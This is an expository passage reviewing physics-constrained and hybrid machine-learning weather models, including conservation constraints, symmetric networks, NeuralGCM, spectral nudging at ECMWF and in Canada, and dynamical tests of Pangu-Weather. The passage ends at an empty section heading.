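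Beucler and colleagues applied a neural network to convection, the rising and sinking of air in storms, which is too small for the grid of a climate model. A network can serve as the parameterisation, estimating how convection redistributes heat and water in each column of air. Earlier networks did not conserve energy exactly, and over a long climate simulation the energy they created could exceed the extra heating from greenhouse gases. The team simulated two years of weather on an ocean-covered planet, training on 42 million columns from the first year and testing on 42 million from the second. The network had 304 inputs and more than 200 outputs, and four quantities had to balance in each column: energy, water, and two kinds of radiation.

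With the soft constraint, violations fell as α increased, but prediction error rose. In principle, obeying these laws does not conflict with predicting accurately, because the laws are linear, so averaging preserves them, as it does the two balances. The conflict must come from imperfect networks and training.

The hard constraint mostly avoided the problem. The network conserved all four quantities to about a billionth of a percent, and its error was within 3% of the best unconstrained network's. Enforcing conservation therefore reduced accuracy very little, though it didn't improve it overall. It did improve predictions of the column's total heating and moistening, which appears in the energy law, but it did not consistently improve predictions of the separate parts of that total or of rainfall. In the three-layer example, too, the total improved while some parts got worse.

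Another way to impose a hard constraint is to have the network predict the flows between cells instead of the changes inside them. Whatever leaves one cell then enters its neighbour, so nothing can appear or vanish. Notes on Climate's *Physical Constraints in ML Weather Forecasting* describes this as an old trick of climate modelling, which Yuval and O'Gorman used in a learned parameterisation. In the three-layer example, the corrected changes amount to 1.5 units moving from the second layer to the first. This method also keeps transfers local, whereas subtracting an equal share from every cell of a global grid would correct a surplus over Asia partly by removing air over Brazil.

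### A comparison of soft and hard constraints in two lakes

The clearest comparison of the two kinds of constraint comes from predicting lake temperatures. Dense water sinks, so density should never decrease with depth. Daw, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Physics-Guided Architecture (PGA) of Neural Networks for Quantifying Uncertainty*, built this rule into a network that works down from the surface and predicts only how much the density increases from each depth to the next. A function that replaces negative numbers with zero prevents any decrease. A few more layers then convert density to temperature.

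They compared this network with a plain LSTM, a type of network for sequential data, and with an LSTM whose loss included a penalty for breaking the density rule. To estimate uncertainty, they used a common method: they ran each network 100 times on every test case, randomly switching off parts of it with a probability of 20%. The table shows the results for networks trained on 40% of the available training data.

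| Lake | Network | Error of single runs (°C) | Error of the average run (°C) | Neighbouring depths with impossible densities, single runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mendota, Wisconsin | Plain | 2.25 | 1.63 | 32% |
| | Soft constraint | 2.30 | 1.62 | 34% |
| | Hard constraint | 2.09 | 1.63 | 1% |
| Falling Creek, Virginia | Plain | 2.96 | 2.27 | 28% |
| | Soft constraint | 2.84 | 2.12 | 27% |
| | Hard constraint | 2.19 | 1.88 | 0% |

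The soft constraint barely changed how often the runs were physically impossible. Daw and colleagues explain that training had fitted one particular set of weights to the rule, and that small random changes to the network could break that fit. The hard constraint held because it doesn't depend on the values of the weights. Violations could still occur, as they did in 1% of runs at Mendota, because the network learns the final step, converting density to temperature, from data.

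The results for accuracy were more mixed. At Mendota, average accuracy across the runs was no better with the hard constraint than without it. At Falling Creek, which had 7,588 measurements compared with Mendota's 35,213, it was clearly better with the constraint. All three networks also received the output of a physics-based lake model, so even the plain one used some physical information.

### Symmetry in the architecture

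A fluid behaves in the same way wherever an experiment takes place and whichever direction the apparatus faces. If one turns the starting state by 90°, the later states should be the same as before but turned by 90°. In general,

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

where f is the forecast, x the starting state and g the change, such as a rotation. Mathematicians call a function with this property equivariant. A theorem by Emmy Noether connects such symmetries to conserved quantities. Wang, Walters and Yu (2020), in *Incorporating Symmetry into Deep Dynamics Models for Improved Generalization*, argue on this basis that a network with the right symmetry is more likely to conserve the matching quantity, though this is not a guarantee.

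Researchers built four symmetries of the equations of fluid motion into standard image networks, one at a time. These networks use convolution, which applies the same small filter at every point, so they already treat all locations alike.

- For uniform motion, the network subtracts the average velocity of each patch, applies the filter, and adds the average back. Adding a constant wind to the input then adds the same wind to the output.
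- For magnitude, it divides each patch by the range of its values and multiplies the result back afterwards.
- For rotation, it ties the filters together so that turning the input turns the output.
- For scale, it applies each filter at seven sizes. The equations require that eddies half as wide and twice as fast develop four times as quickly, so the network rescales space, time and speed together.

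The test case was a simulated layer of fluid heated from below. On ordinary test data, the symmetric networks had about the same RMSE as the plain ones, but their errors in the kinetic energy spectrum were 31% lower on average. The spectrum describes how the flow's energy is divided among large and small eddies.

Building in symmetry made a bigger difference when Wang, Walters and Yu randomly rotated, rescaled or otherwise transformed the data in both training and testing. It then lowered RMSE by 34% on average, and by half, from 1.50 to 0.75, for changes of magnitude.

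A simpler alternative is to train a plain network on extra, transformed copies of the data. Wang, Walters and Yu tried this with a training set three times the original size, and the symmetric networks still did much better on transformed flows. Wang and colleagues suggest that a plain network may not have enough capacity to learn both the symmetry and the behaviour of the fluid. These results are good evidence that symmetric networks use data more efficiently. They are weaker evidence that the networks generalise to physically different conditions, such as a warmer climate or a record storm, because a rotated flow is the same flow seen from another angle.

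They also ran tests on ocean currents from a reanalysis. They trained the networks on parts of the Atlantic, Indian and North Pacific oceans, then predicted currents at later dates in those regions and in a part of the South Pacific excluded from training. All the symmetric networks had a lower RMSE than the plain ones.

The atmosphere has fewer symmetries than the bare equations. Gravity acts in one direction, the Coriolis effect varies with latitude, and mountains are fixed in place. Wang, Walters and Yu note that their argument holds strictly only if external forces and boundaries share the symmetry. If they don't, a hard constraint forces the network to be wrong.

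### Structure borrowed from turbulence modelling

Some designs use physical knowledge without enforcing a law. Engineers who simulate turbulence often split the flow into three parts:

w = w̄ + w̃ + w′

Here w̄ is the slowly changing average flow, w̃ the larger eddies and w′ the smallest ones. The engineers separate these parts with fixed formulas for averaging over space and time. Wang, Kashinath and colleagues replaced the formulas with trainable filters in their network, TF-Net. Each part of the flow passes through its own set of layers, and a shared set combines the outputs into a forecast.

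TF-Net was trained on 6,000 short sequences of simulated convection and used to forecast up to 60 steps ahead. Its RMSE was 11.1% lower than the best competing network's, and its error in divergence was 64.2% lower. TF-Net had 15.9 million weights, compared with 25 million for a standard U-Net, and took about two-thirds as long to pass through the training data.

TF-Net's predictions had less divergence than the other networks' even without the divergence penalty. Its structure seems to have made physically reasonable flows easier to learn, although its design doesn't guarantee them. The simulation data contained no noise, so the experiment didn't test how well TF-Net performs on imperfect measurements.

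### Statistical constraints on generative models

A penalty can also apply to a large set of outputs rather than to each output separately. This is useful for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces artificial maps and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Each map can look realistic even when the set as a whole is wrong, for example if strong winds occur in two places at the same time too rarely.

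Wu, Kashinath and colleagues (2019), in *Enforcing Statistical Constraints in Generative Adversarial Networks for Modeling Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, added a term to the loss for this. It compares the covariance of the generated maps, which measures how values at different points vary together, with the covariance of the training maps:

L = L_GAN + λ·‖Cov(generated) − Cov(training)‖²

The number λ sets the strength of the constraint. On simulated convection, the constrained GAN reproduced the physical properties of the flow more faithfully and needed up to 80% less training time. This is the most direct support for the survey's claim about shorter training. However, the constraint comes from the training data, not a physical law, so it would pull the results towards the old statistics if the climate changed. Wang, Kashinath and colleagues also point out that this work modelled only spatial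 patterns, without forecasting how they change, and that such penalties are hard to tune.

### Global weather and noisy starting points

The survey links to seven collections of code, and none appears to be for forecasting the real global atmosphere. The closest is a network with a spatial transformer, a component that can shift, turn and stretch a pattern. Chattopadhyay, Mustafa and colleagues tested it on an idealised two-layer atmosphere in *Equivariance-preserving Deep Spatial Transformers for Auto-regressive Data-driven Forecasting of Geophysical Turbulence*, and it made useful predictions up to nine days ahead.

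Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2021) applied a spatial transformer to real weather in *Towards physically consistent data-driven weather forecasting*. They trained a U-Net on the height of the 500 hPa surface from ERA5, on a coarse grid of 32 by 64 points. The network first compresses each map to 8 by 16 points. The transformer then shifts, rotates and stretches the compressed map using six parameters, and the remaining layers expand the result into a forecast for 12 hours later. The team expected the transformer to help with the large waves in the mid-latitude winds, which turn and stretch as they break.

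Over 30 forecasts, the average anomaly correlation fell to 0.6 after about 5.5 days with the transformer and 3.75 days without it, a reported gain of 45%. The two networks were otherwise alike, so the transformer probably caused the improvement. But the baseline was weak by present standards, and it is less clear that the gain came from physics. The published version, *Towards physics-inspired data-driven weather forecasting* (2022), replaced "physically consistent" in the title with "physics-inspired" and states that the transformer does not make the whole network equivariant.

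In this study, Chattopadhyay and colleagues also added random errors to every point of the starting map, with a standard deviation of half or all of the normal variation in height. They supplied a new noisy map every 24 hours and blended it with the forecast by data assimilation. The network needed so little computing power that they could use 4,097 forecasts to estimate the likely errors, compared with the usual 50 to 100 at weather centres. Over ten days the RMSE stayed below 30 m with the smaller noise and below 80 m with the larger.

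The system was therefore stable, but the experiment didn't include the plain U-Net under the same noise, so it doesn't show that the transformer made the system more robust. In the other studies, Daw and colleagues disturbed the network rather than its inputs, and Wang, Walters and Yu transformed their data without adding measurement errors. The early case for physics-informed models contained little evidence about how they handle imperfect initial conditions.

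### Where the line between physics and design blurs

Every architecture makes some assumptions about the data. *Advanced DL Methods Climate Data*, a set of slides from the German Climate Computing Centre (DKRZ), lists several that suit physical fields, including that influences are mostly local and that the same pattern can occur anywhere. A network without these assumptions has to learn them from data, and may not succeed. Dueben and Bauer's local network made both assumptions.

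Spherical Fourier neural operators are harder to classify. Bonev and colleagues introduced them in 2023 in *Spherical Fourier Neural Operators*. An ordinary Fourier neural operator splits a map into waves of different lengths, multiplies each wave by a learned number and adds the waves back together. This lets distant places influence one another in a single layer. But the standard Fourier transform treats the map as a flat sheet whose opposite edges meet, so the North Pole is next to the South Pole. Bonev and colleagues found that this led to artefacts and a loss of energy.

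Their version uses spherical harmonics, which are the natural wave patterns on a ball:

u = Σ û(l,m)·Y(l,m)

Here u is the weather field, each Y(l,m) is a wave pattern, and û(l,m) is the amount of that pattern in the field. The index l sets the wavelength, and m distinguishes patterns with the same l. The filter multiplies all patterns with the same l by the same learned number. Rotating the globe mixes only patterns with the same l, so rotating the filter's input rotates its output in the same way. Other layers then process each point separately.

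The design contains no equation of motion, conservation law or balance between wind and pressure, so under a strict definition it is purely data-driven. Yet it ran stably for a full year, or 1,460 six-hour steps, and its weather remained physically plausible. The flat-map U-Cast remains stable for only about 20 days, though the two models differ in many other ways. Building the planet's shape into a network may be as useful for forecasting as building in a conservation law. A network without physical equations can also owe part of its success to what its designers knew about the Earth.

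### Scarce data and changing conditions

The success of unconstrained networks shows that physical constraints are not essential for medium-range forecasting, but they may help more where data are scarce. Data are most plentiful for global forecasting, while most lakes have only scattered measurements. When Daw and colleagues reduced the training data for Falling Creek, all three networks' errors rose, but the hard-constrained network's rose most slowly. Luo and colleagues describe reducing the need for data and improving generalisation as the main purposes of putting physical equations into the loss.

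The evidence is more mixed for conditions unlike the training data. Beucler and colleagues caution that obeying conservation laws does not guarantee good results far outside that data, such as in the tropics of a warmer climate. This may be because their four laws left about 200 outputs free, so the network could conserve energy perfectly and still put the heat at the wrong height. In a global forecast such as FuXi's, with about 73 million numbers, a rule that fixes the total mass of air removes only one degree of freedom. A symmetry or a local balance applies at every point and restricts the network much more, although it can do harm if the atmosphere doesn't obey it exactly.

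Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2024), in *Climate-invariant machine learning*, had more success by changing the inputs. Warm air can hold more water vapour, so a network that takes the amount of vapour as input will receive values in a warmer climate that were absent from its training data. Relative humidity, which compares that amount with the most the air can hold, stays in roughly the same range. With rescaled inputs like this, networks for small-scale processes remained accurate across a wide range of climates in three atmospheric models. The networks were tested on stored model output, which is easier than running them in a long simulation, where their errors feed back into their inputs.

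## The case for keeping the equation solver and learning the rest

Hybrid models keep the equation solver and use a neural network only for what the solver leaves out. The equations of motion are known, and computers solve them well for anything larger than a grid cell. The weak part of an NWP model is its parameterisations of smaller processes such as clouds, so it makes sense to learn those from data. The main difficulty is that errors feed back into the running simulation.

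*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* counts 376,578 lines of code in the atmospheric model of NOAA, the US agency responsible for weather forecasting. Only 42,387 of them solve the equations of motion, and the other 334,191 are parameterisations.

Developers of earlier hybrids usually trained the network on its own, using stored examples, and then inserted it into a solver. Small errors could push the simulation into states missing from the training data, where the network made larger errors and the simulation drifted or became unstable. Google's NeuralGCM, released in 2023, was the first global model whose network was trained while connected to the solver.

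### How NeuralGCM makes a forecast

An encoder first converts an ERA5 state into the solver's coordinates. ERA5 data are on pressure levels, some of which lie below ground in mountainous areas. The solver's 32 levels follow the terrain, each at a fixed fraction of the surface pressure. The encoder interpolates between the two sets of levels and adds a small correction from a neural network. Without this correction, the starting state is slightly out of balance, and spurious fast waves contaminate the forecast. Unbalanced data caused a similar problem in Richardson's forecast.

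The model then steps forward in time according to

∂x/∂t = D(x) + N(x)

where x is the state of the atmosphere, D(x) is the rate of change given by the equations of motion, and N(x) is the rate of change that the network adds. The solver calculates D for seven variables: the rotation and divergence of the wind, temperature, surface pressure, water vapour, cloud water and cloud ice. It uses a standard simplified form of the equations that assumes hydrostatic balance.

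The network works on one vertical column of air at a time, with the same weights for every column. Its inputs include the state of the column, the incoming sunlight, the sea surface temperature and the horizontal gradients of the weather variables. Each location also has its own list of 8 or 32 learned numbers, which can encode local peculiarities. Because the network handles columns separately, the solver handles nearly all the movement of air, heat and moisture from place to place.

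The solver takes steps of 3.75 to 12 minutes, depending on the grid. The network's contribution changes more slowly, so the model recalculates it only every 30 or 60 minutes. At the end, a decoder converts the result back to pressure levels, again with a learned correction.

When the developers mapped N for one moment in August 2020, they found plausible patterns. The network warmed the land where it was day and cooled it where it was night, and it slowed the wind near the ground, much as friction does. However, it outputs only the combined effect of all the small-scale processes, so nobody can tell how much of the warming came from clouds and how much from radiation.

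### Training through the solver

Google's developers made the solver differentiable, so a computer can work out how a small change in any network weight would alter the forecast, even after hundreds of solver steps. They first trained the network on forecasts of 6 or 12 hours and gradually lengthened them to about three days, adjusting the weights to reduce the error each time. The network therefore learned to handle the states that the whole model produces, including those that contain errors.

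The length of the forecasts used in training mattered a great deal. A coarse version trained only on forecasts of up to 12 hours had larger errors and was much less stable. One trained only on one-hour forecasts became unstable within a few days.

The stochastic version produces ensembles by adding random maps to the inputs of the encoder and the column network. Training adjusted how large the patterns in these maps were and how long they lasted. The loss was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), calculated from two forecasts per starting state over periods of up to five days.

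The solver also needs numerical filters to remain stable. After each step of length Δt, the model multiplies every wave in the solution by

exp[−(Δt/τ)·((k−c)/(1−c))^(2p)]

Here k is the wavenumber as a fraction of the highest one the grid can represent, so k = 1 for the shortest wave. The time τ sets the strength of the filter, waves with k below c pass unchanged, and p controls how sharply the damping sets in. The model uses a strong and a weak filter. With the settings for the 1.4° grid, the shortest waves lose almost two-thirds of their amplitude every eight minutes, while waves twice as long lose only about a sixth in a day. Such filters are common in NWP models, but they serve to keep the calculation stable and are not part of the equations of motion, so even the solver in a hybrid model is not pure physics.

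### Scores and cost

NeuralGCM has versions with grid spacings of 2.8°, 1.4° and 0.7° (about 310, 155 and 78 km at the equator). The tests covered 732 forecasts from 2020. Over the first one to three days, the 0.7° version and GraphCast had the lowest RMSE, ahead of Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's single forecast, although GraphCast's grid is almost three times finer than the 0.7° version's. The 1.4° ensemble had a lower CRPS than ECMWF's ensemble for almost all variables and forecast lengths, except at the very start of the forecast. This agrees with the scores in U-Cast's later comparison.

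Rain was a weakness of the original version, which predicted only the difference between precipitation and evaporation and underestimated extremes in the tropics. In *Neural general circulation models for modeling precipitation*, Yuval, Langmore and colleagues (2026) trained a 2.8° version directly on satellite measurements of rain, which is possible because the solver is differentiable. It outperformed ECMWF's ensemble in medium-range precipitation forecasts, a strong result for such a coarse grid, although rain scores can vary with the measurements used to check them. The preprint, *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024), adds that the team trained several models from different random starting points and kept the most stable one.

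A ten-day NeuralGCM forecast takes 12 seconds on one core of a Google AI chip at 1.4° resolution and two minutes at 0.7°. Its developers estimate that it needs 1,000 to 100,000 times less computing than physics-based models of similar skill. Most of that saving comes from its grid, which is 8 to 40 times coarser, so its forecasts are also less detailed.

NeuralGCM needs more computation than data-driven models. GraphCast takes about a minute to produce a forecast on a grid with nearly eight times as many points as NeuralGCM's 0.7° version. It covers six hours in one step, while NeuralGCM's solver needs 96. The NeuralGCM ensemble trained for ten days on 128 chips, whereas U-Cast scored slightly better after the equivalent of 12 days on one chip. The chips differ, so the roughly hundredfold gap in chip-days is only a rough comparison, but it is hard to argue for the solver on grounds of computational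 efficiency.

### What the solver contributes

The developers removed the solver from the 2.8° version and trained the remaining network to forecast alone. The hybrid was more accurate, but both versions improved at a similar rate as the developers added training years, so the solver did not reduce the amount of data needed. Training the hybrid on more than the latest 21 years of data did not improve it. This counts against the idea that known physics makes up for scarce data, at least for global weather. The comparison also favoured the hybrid, because a network that handles each column separately is badly suited to learning how weather moves horizontally. GraphCast, which passes information between neighbouring points, would have been a fairer comparison.

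Another test favours the hybrid. With training data ending in 2017, GraphCast's errors tended to increase for forecasts of later years, up to 2022, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend. The solver may be the reason, but the two models differ in many other ways.

*Benchmarking Atmospheric Circulation Variability in an AI Emulator, ACE2* (Baxter, Pahlavan and colleagues, 2025) examines longer simulations. ACE2 is a data-driven model from the Allen Institute for AI that uses spherical Fourier neural operators and takes six-hour steps. The team ran ACE2 and the 2.8° NeuralGCM 37 times each from starting dates in 1980, using observed sea surface temperatures for both. They then compared the results with ERA5 for 1981 to 2014. They used a version of NeuralGCM that holds the average surface pressure fixed, and all 37 of its runs remained stable. With the original version, only 22 of 37 forty-year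 runs had finished.

They examined four patterns that depend on interactions between waves and the average winds.

| Pattern | ACE2 | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|
| Waves of rain and cloud along the equator | Realistic, but the fastest waves are too weak | Realistic, but the fastest eastward waves are weaker than in ACE2 |
| Momentum carried by weather systems near the southern jet stream | Right pattern, too weak | Right pattern, slightly too strong |
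| Reversal of the winds in the tropical stratosphere, about every 28 months from start to start | Swings of about the right size, but no regular cycle | No regular cycle; most runs stay in one wind direction |
| Poleward drift of wind anomalies in the Southern Hemisphere, with a 150-day cycle | No consistent cycle | No consistent cycle, though individual anomalies last about as long as they should |

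Baxter and colleagues found no significant difference between the models overall. ACE2 reproduced the fast patterns without a solver, so a solver does not seem necessary for those. NeuralGCM has a solver but did not reproduce the slow patterns, so having one does not seem to be enough. Physics-based climate models also have difficulty reproducing both slow patterns, although some do produce a 28-month cycle in the stratosphere.

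The likely causes are training and vertical resolution, which have little to do with the solver. Both models trained on forecasts of hours to days, so errors in a wind cycle lasting over two years barely affected the loss. NeuralGCM's loss also excluded everything above the 30 hPa level, and ACE2 has only one layer for most of the stratosphere. Because the models have different grids and training schedules, the study cannot isolate the solver's effect. The hybrid's clearest advantage was in the momentum carried by weather systems, and Baxter and colleagues think this advantage may come from its design.

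### What data-driven models still take from physical ones

Another argument for keeping equation solvers holds even if a network makes the better forecast. According to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, AI "shifts, rather than removes, the need for dynamical modeling". Physical models supply training data and initial conditions, and they also help produce the analyses that developers score the forecasts against. An error in the physical model can therefore end up in both the training data and the test.

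The networks' low energy use depends on this earlier work too. Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Aware Earth System Science*, cite an estimate that data-driven models, including their training, use 21 to 1,273 times less energy over a year of operation than a physics-based model. The estimate is based on published figures for training and running the models, so it seems to leave out the energy used to produce the reanalysis. None of the weather models they assessed had published measurements of its energy use.

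This is a stronger argument for keeping a physical model somewhere in the system than for using one to produce the final forecast. ERA5 already exists, and a weather centre could stop making ten-day forecasts with a solver but still use one to prepare initial conditions, because data assimilation needs only a short forecast to combine with the observations.

Some researchers want to replace that part as well. One approach keeps data assimilation but uses a generative network to fill the gaps between observations with plausible weather states. Researchers have used this to make kilometre-scale maps of surface weather from station measurements. A more radical approach, used in Aardvark Weather and ECMWF's GraphDOP, trains a network to forecast directly from raw observations. If this works well enough, a forecast will need neither a reanalysis nor an analysis.

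*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* argues that even these systems rely on observational products that depend on physical modelling. For example, a satellite measures radiation, which has to be converted into a rain rate or a wind speed using physics. This dependence is much weaker, though, because such conversions don't require simulating the whole atmosphere.

Observation-trained systems such as the one ECMWF is testing had not displaced the others by late 2026. According to the same October review, most AI weather models still begin from an analysed state.

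### How forecasting centres combine the two

The simplest arrangement is to run both kinds of model and give forecasters both results, as ECMWF does with AIFS and IFS. NOAA has done the same since December 2025. Its model for single AI forecasts, AIGFS, is GraphCast with further training. According to TechSpot, a 16-day AIGFS forecast takes about 40 minutes and uses 0.3% of the computing needed by NOAA's physics-based model. NOAA also runs a 31-member AI ensemble, AIGEFS. ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) reports that AIGEFS extends useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours compared with the physics-based ensemble, GEFS, while using 9% of the computing power. AIGEFS still starts from GEFS's initial conditions, according to NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*.

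NOAA then pools the two ensembles into one with 62 members, called HGEFS. In the agency's initial tests, reported in insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), the pooled ensemble consistently outperformed both of its parts. Simple statistics can explain much of this. If two forecasts have the same error variance σ² and their errors have correlation r, the error variance of their average is

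σ²(1 + r)/2

With an error correlation of r = 0.6, averaging the two models' forecasts cuts the error variance by a fifth. This gain requires only that the models make different errors, so it doesn't show that either one has made the other more physical.

Canada links the models more closely. Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026) announced on 27 May that its new global system was operational. GEML, an AI model based on GraphCast, makes a forecast first. The physics-based model then makes its own, while a correction called spectral nudging gently pulls its large-scale weather patterns towards GEML's. Smaller patterns, including those that matter for heavy rain and severe storms, develop according to the physical equations. The agency kept the physics-based model because GEML predicts too few variables for daily forecasting and smooths out fine detail.

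In NeuralGCM, the solver handles the large scales and the network handles the small ones, while in the Canadian system the network guides the large scales. This challenges the original argument, which assumed that the large-scale equations did not need to be learned. One explanation is that the equations are sound but errors from the parameterisations spread into the large-scale flow. NeuralGCM's results fit this explanation, since it keeps the equations, replaces the parameterisations and forecasts about as well as the data-driven models.

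ECMWF has tested the same method. Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts*, added a term to the IFS equations for temperature (adjusted for moisture) and for the rotation of the wind:

∂X/∂t = … − (X_IFS − X_AIFS)/τ, with τ = 12 hours

If a large-scale area is 2 K warmer in IFS than in AIFS, the nudging term cools it at first by a sixth of a degree per hour. The term applies only below the stratosphere and to wavelengths longer than 2,000 km, where AIFS performs best. It takes about 12 hours to reach full strength because IFS forecasts are better without nudging at the start.

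In *Hybrid forecasting*, Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues compared daily forecasts from June 2024 to February 2026. Nudging made IFS forecasts useful for up to 1.5 days longer in the tropics and 12 to 18 hours longer elsewhere, and increased the computing needed to run IFS by 13%. The number of very poor six-day forecasts fell from 32 to 17 across Europe, North America and East Asia. Errors in the tracks of tropical cyclones shrank by up to about 50 km, and the storms kept the realistic strength they have in IFS. The team also checked that nudging had not damaged the conservation of energy or angular momentum.

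But most of these gains came from AIFS, which was often better on its own. It had about a day's advantage over the nudged system in the tropics, slightly better cyclone tracks, and clearly better forecasts of rain and of temperature near the ground. The nudged system was better for wind near the ground up to day five and for cyclone strength, and it also produces every variable that IFS does.

*Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for an ensemble. Each of 50 IFS members was nudged toward its own AIFS member, so that nudging did not make all the forecasts alike. After the first 12 hours, maximum winds in tropical cyclones were 10 to 15 knots too weak in both IFS and the nudged ensemble, and 23 to 30 knots too weak in AIFS. Much of that difference probably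 comes from grid spacing, which is 9 km in IFS and 28 km in AIFS. An AI model with a finer grid could therefore remove part of the reason for nudging.

ECMWF's papers present nudging as research, and Polichtchouk and colleagues list some obstacles to daily use. For example, forecasters calibrate their products with forecasts of past years, but AIFS was trained on many of those years and may seem more accurate on them than it really is. The AI model may also need retraining whenever ECMWF changes its analysis.

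The operational Canadian system has limits of its own. Separovic, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Global Weather Prediction at ECCC Using Spectral-Nudging-Based Hybrid NWP-MLWP Modelling*, report negligible improvement in the first three days and fairly small gains near the ground. Nudging affects only wavelengths above roughly 2,200 km, because GEML weakens shorter waves. They trace this to its training on squared error. For waves of a given length, the error is proportional to

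(1 − Γ)² + 2Γ(1 − ρ)

where Γ is the strength of the forecast waves relative to the real ones and ρ measures how well the two line up. The error is smallest when Γ = ρ. If the network can place a wave only well enough to reach ρ = 0.3, it scores best by making the wave 30% as strong as it should be.

The Canadian team changed the loss to remove this incentive and then nudged shorter waves as well. Errors on days two to five were 5–15% lower than in the physics-based model alone. But from day three in winter and day six in summer, the new version was up to 10% worse than the standard nudged system. Separovic and colleagues aim to extend nudging to Canada's kilometre-scale regional models in 2027 and its global ensemble in 2028.

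## Do data-driven models respond to disturbances as the atmosphere does?

Canada and ECMWF have both used a network to steer the large-scale flow in a model that solves the physical equations, so it matters how the network predicts that flow. Forecast scores cannot show this, because many different functions give the same forecasts for the states in the archive. Some researchers therefore disturb the starting state in ways not found in the archive and check whether the forecast changes as the equations imply. Others trace a forecast back to the parts of the starting state it depended on, or examine the numbers inside the network.

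### One disturbance in a still atmosphere

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested Pangu-Weather with disturbances confined to one region. Nothing in the network's training limits how far an influence can travel in a single step. Heights over Japan correlate with heights over Canada in past weather data, so a network that had learned only such correlations could respond to a new trough near Japan by immediately changing the weather over Canada. In the real atmosphere the disturbance has to travel there, and outside the tropics its energy covers at most a few thousand kilometres a day. Hakim and Masanam expected Pangu-Weather to produce such unrealistically immediate responses far from the disturbance.

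On a real weather map everything is already changing, which makes the effect of one disturbance hard to see. They therefore started from the average weather of a season, x̄. The average is not a steady state for the network, which changes it in one step by N(x̄) − x̄. Hakim and Masanam subtracted that same change after every step:

x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

The term f is an optional forcing applied at every step, such as steady heating. If f is zero and the forecast starts from x̄, the two N terms cancel and the forecast stays at x̄. Any later departure from x̄ must therefore come from the disturbance.

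The tropical heating experiment warmed the model's air around 120°E, within 15° of the equator and up to the 200 hPa level, by 0.1 K a day in the average northern winter. After five days the 500 hPa surface had risen slightly over the heated region and fallen to the north of it. A chain of highs and lows then spread downstream in both hemispheres, more strongly in the northern, where the winter jet stream guides such waves better. Near the ground, winds converged along the equator towards the western end of the heated region, with a cyclonic swirl on either side. This is the Matsuno–Gill pattern, the textbook response to steady tropical heating.

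The size of the response is harder to judge. On day 5, the height changes were small enough to plot with contours 0.3 m apart. By day 20 they exceeded 100 m, although the accumulated heating had only quadrupled. Much of the energy for the later growth probably came from the jet stream rather than the heating. Hakim and Masanam compared the pattern of the response, but not its amplitude, with the classical results.

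The next test started with a trough off Asia at 40°N, 150°E, where Pacific storms often begin. The trough tapered to zero 2,000 km from its center. Within two days it had moved to the central Pacific, with a high on each side and a surface cyclone to the east of the upper trough. By day 4 it had spread into a packet of waves that reached western North America, and the surface cyclone lay almost directly under the trough, as it does in a mature storm. Smaller cyclones with warm cores appeared behind it. They resembled polar lows, which form where cold air crosses warmer water. With average summer conditions, the same experiment produced much weaker cyclones and no polar lows.

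Hakim and Masanam then kept only that trough's 500 hPa height anomaly. The initial state had heights lowered by up to 100 m with no matching change in wind or temperature, so it was far out of geostrophic balance.

| Hours | Deepest height anomaly | Wind around the low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 m | None |
| 1 | −89 m | About 5 m/s, blowing inward |
| 3 | −74 m | Up to about 10 m/s, still inward but turned clockwise |
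| 6 | −58 m | Nearly parallel to the height contours |

This is how the atmosphere should move towards geostrophic balance, with the hollow partly filling as its energy goes into the wind. The timing is also plausible. At 40°N the Coriolis force turns freely moving air by 90° in just under five hours, and Hakim and Masanam compare the result with a quarter turn of a Foucault pendulum, which takes about nine hours. When they moved the hollow to the equator, the wind turned more slowly, and in opposite directions on either side of the equator.

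**Hurricane seeds.** Finally, Hakim and Masanam added areas of low pressure of varying strength to the average late-summer atmosphere at 15°N, 40°W. Only lows of about 5 hPa or stronger intensified, and they did so rapidly. The storms followed the usual path around the subtropical high, and stronger ones tracked further north, as theory predicts. When Hakim and Masanam repeated one of the rapidly intensifying cases with all the water vapour removed from the starting state, the low decayed.

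### How much a pattern matcher could do

The signals spread outward from the source in every experiment. This is evidence that the network doesn't rely on long-distance correlations, but it may still have learned what usually happens next in familiar local situations. Although the seasonal average is smoother than any map in the archive, it lies in the middle of the archive's range. Hakim and Masanam also built the trough and the hurricane seeds from correlations in ERA5, and every winter provides many examples of troughs off Asia that become Pacific storms.

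The same objection applies to the hurricane results. Weak tropical lows usually fade and hurricanes don't form in dry air, so a network could reproduce both outcomes by association. Hakim and Masanam describe the humidity result as a learned association between water vapour and storm development, since Pangu-Weather does not calculate the heat that condensation releases.

The height anomaly is much harder to explain this way, because ERA5 contains nothing like a 100 m dip in height with no wind around it. A network that had learned only what balanced weather looks like might still correct such a state, but it would probably produce the full circulation around the low immediately. Instead, the air first flowed inward and then turned. Pangu-Weather's one-, three- and six-hour networks together produced this correct sequence even though Huawei trained them independently. This is probably the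 best single piece of evidence that a data-driven model has learned some dynamics and not only typical weather.

The agreement is only "qualitative, if not quantitative", in Hakim and Masanam's words. They chose the experiments subjectively, tested one model, and did not run the same cases in an NWP model. The height experiment would be difficult to repeat in an NWP model because unbalanced starting states set off rapid oscillations that are hard to resolve or filter out.

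In a later talk, *Dynamical Tests For Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Models*, Hakim (2025) listed what had looked wrong. The response to the hollow on the equator stayed too close to its source and lacked long waves. The forecast also jumped every three hours, with the largest jump at 24 hours, because Pangu-Weather switches between networks whose outputs differ slightly. He proposed that developers publish results from a standard set of physical tests alongside their RMSE, since models with similar scores might differ on these tests.

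### Repeats on other models

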